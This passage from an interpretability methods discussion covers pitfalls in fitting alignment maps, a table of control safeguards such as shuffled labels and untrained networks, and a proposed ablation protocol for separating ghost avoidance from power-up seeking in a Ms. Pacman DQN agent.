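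If the alignment map can be any invertible function, including a nonlinear one, it could act as a lookup table. It could identify each state from its activity, compute the ghost's position itself, and output a replacement activity that produces the desired action. Even an untrained network might then pass the test, because the map would be doing almost all the computation. Restricting the map to rotations or well-behaved linear maps makes this much harder, but a linear map can still fit noise. For example, a linear readout of a 512-neuron layer can fit any labels for 500 states if their activities are linearly independent.

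Even a genuine alignment between a network and a proposed algorithm may not be the only one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe alignment as necessary but not sufficient for showing that the network implements the algorithm. They cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who found that several algorithms can fit one circuit and several circuits can fit one algorithm.

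The usual safeguards each guard against a different false result:

| Safeguard | False result it exposes |
|---|---|
| test on games that the fit did not use | the map has memorised particular states |
| refit with shuffled labels | the map can separate almost anything |
| repeat on an untrained network | the fit relies on information in the screen that any network would pass on |
| compare with random subspaces of equal dimension | removing any subspace of this size has the same effect |
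| compare with subspaces that hold equal variance | the chosen subspace matters only because the activity varies so much along it |

A comparison subspace needs to match the fitted subspace in variance as well as dimension. A random 10-dimensional subspace of a 512-neuron layer contains about 2% of the variance on average, while a fitted one might contain most of it. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span a subspace, and $C$ is the covariance matrix of the layer's activations, the variance removed with that subspace is the sum of the diagonal entries of $U^\top C U$. An experimenter can pick comparison subspaces with the same sum.

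### A protocol for a Ms. Pacman agent

A DQN like DuPlessie's, with two dense layers of 512 neurons, would be a good subject for these tests. The two functions are avoiding ghosts and seeking power-ups.

1. **Train several agents.** Five DQNs with different random starting weights would show whether a result depends on one training run. Record complete games and divide them into one group for fitting, one for choosing settings and one for the final test. Dividing by frame would put nearly identical states in different groups.
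2. **Build test states in which each function can vary alone.** Using the emulator, make four versions of each state: with and without a dangerous ghost nearby, and with and without a power-up nearby. Score ghost avoidance by how often the agent moves away from the ghost when there is no power-up, and power-up seeking by how often it moves towards the power-up when there is no ghost. Keep the versions with both for the swaps in step 6.
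3. **Divide each dense layer in four ways.** Use sets of neurons, sets of SAE features, rotated subspaces and subspaces from an invertible map. Choose all of them on the fitting games, and match them for the variance they remove.
4. **Ablate the parts singly and together.** Use both mean ablation and resampling, because zero would exaggerate the role of neurons that are always active. Measure both functions on the test states, then let the agent play whole games and count deaths and power-ups collected.
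5. **Compute the dissociation index** for each division, and repeat the analysis with the controls in the table above. The untrained network has no skill to lose, so use it only for the swaps in step 6.
6. **Swap each part between versions of a state that differ only in the ghost's position.** The agent's response to the ghost should change, while its response to the power-up should stay the same. Then do the reverse with the power-up's position.

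The second step is the most important because the functions are linked in ordinary play. A power-up makes the ghosts edible, so an agent with a ghost close behind has an extra reason to seek a power-up. Joshi and colleagues likewise argue that testing whether a language model represents sentiment separately from topic requires cases where one changes and the other does not.

The first dense layer is a better place to look for separate functions than the last hidden layer, where the network may have already merged them. For example, a ghost on the right and a power-up on the left both make "left" a better move. By the last hidden layer, the network may have combined them into a single preference for "left", and no map could then separate the two.

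The results would favour the hypotheses as follows:

| Result on the test games | Hypothesis it favours |
|---|---|
| small sets of neurons dissociate the functions about as well as fitted subspaces, and single neurons already have selective effects | single neurons |
| SAE features dissociate them clearly better than neurons and about as well as fitted subspaces, and a second SAE finds similar features | SAE features |
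| ablating neurons harms both functions, but a rotation or invertible map separates them far better than with shuffled labels | rotated subspaces |
| ablating any one part has almost no effect, but ablating several together removes one function | a redundant code |
| no division does better than its controls, and every large ablation harms both functions | no separable parts |

The result might also differ between layers or agents. If neurons separated the functions in one agent, but only rotated subspaces separated them in the other four, neurons would be good units for that agent but not for DQNs in general.

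The last row needs an extra check, because the search could miss parts that exist. One way to test the search is to run it on a DQN trained on two unrelated games, with an input that indicates which game it is playing. The results for softplus networks suggest that the two games should be fairly easy to separate. If the search can't separate them either, its failure in Ms. Pacman is only weak evidence about how the agent avoids ghosts.
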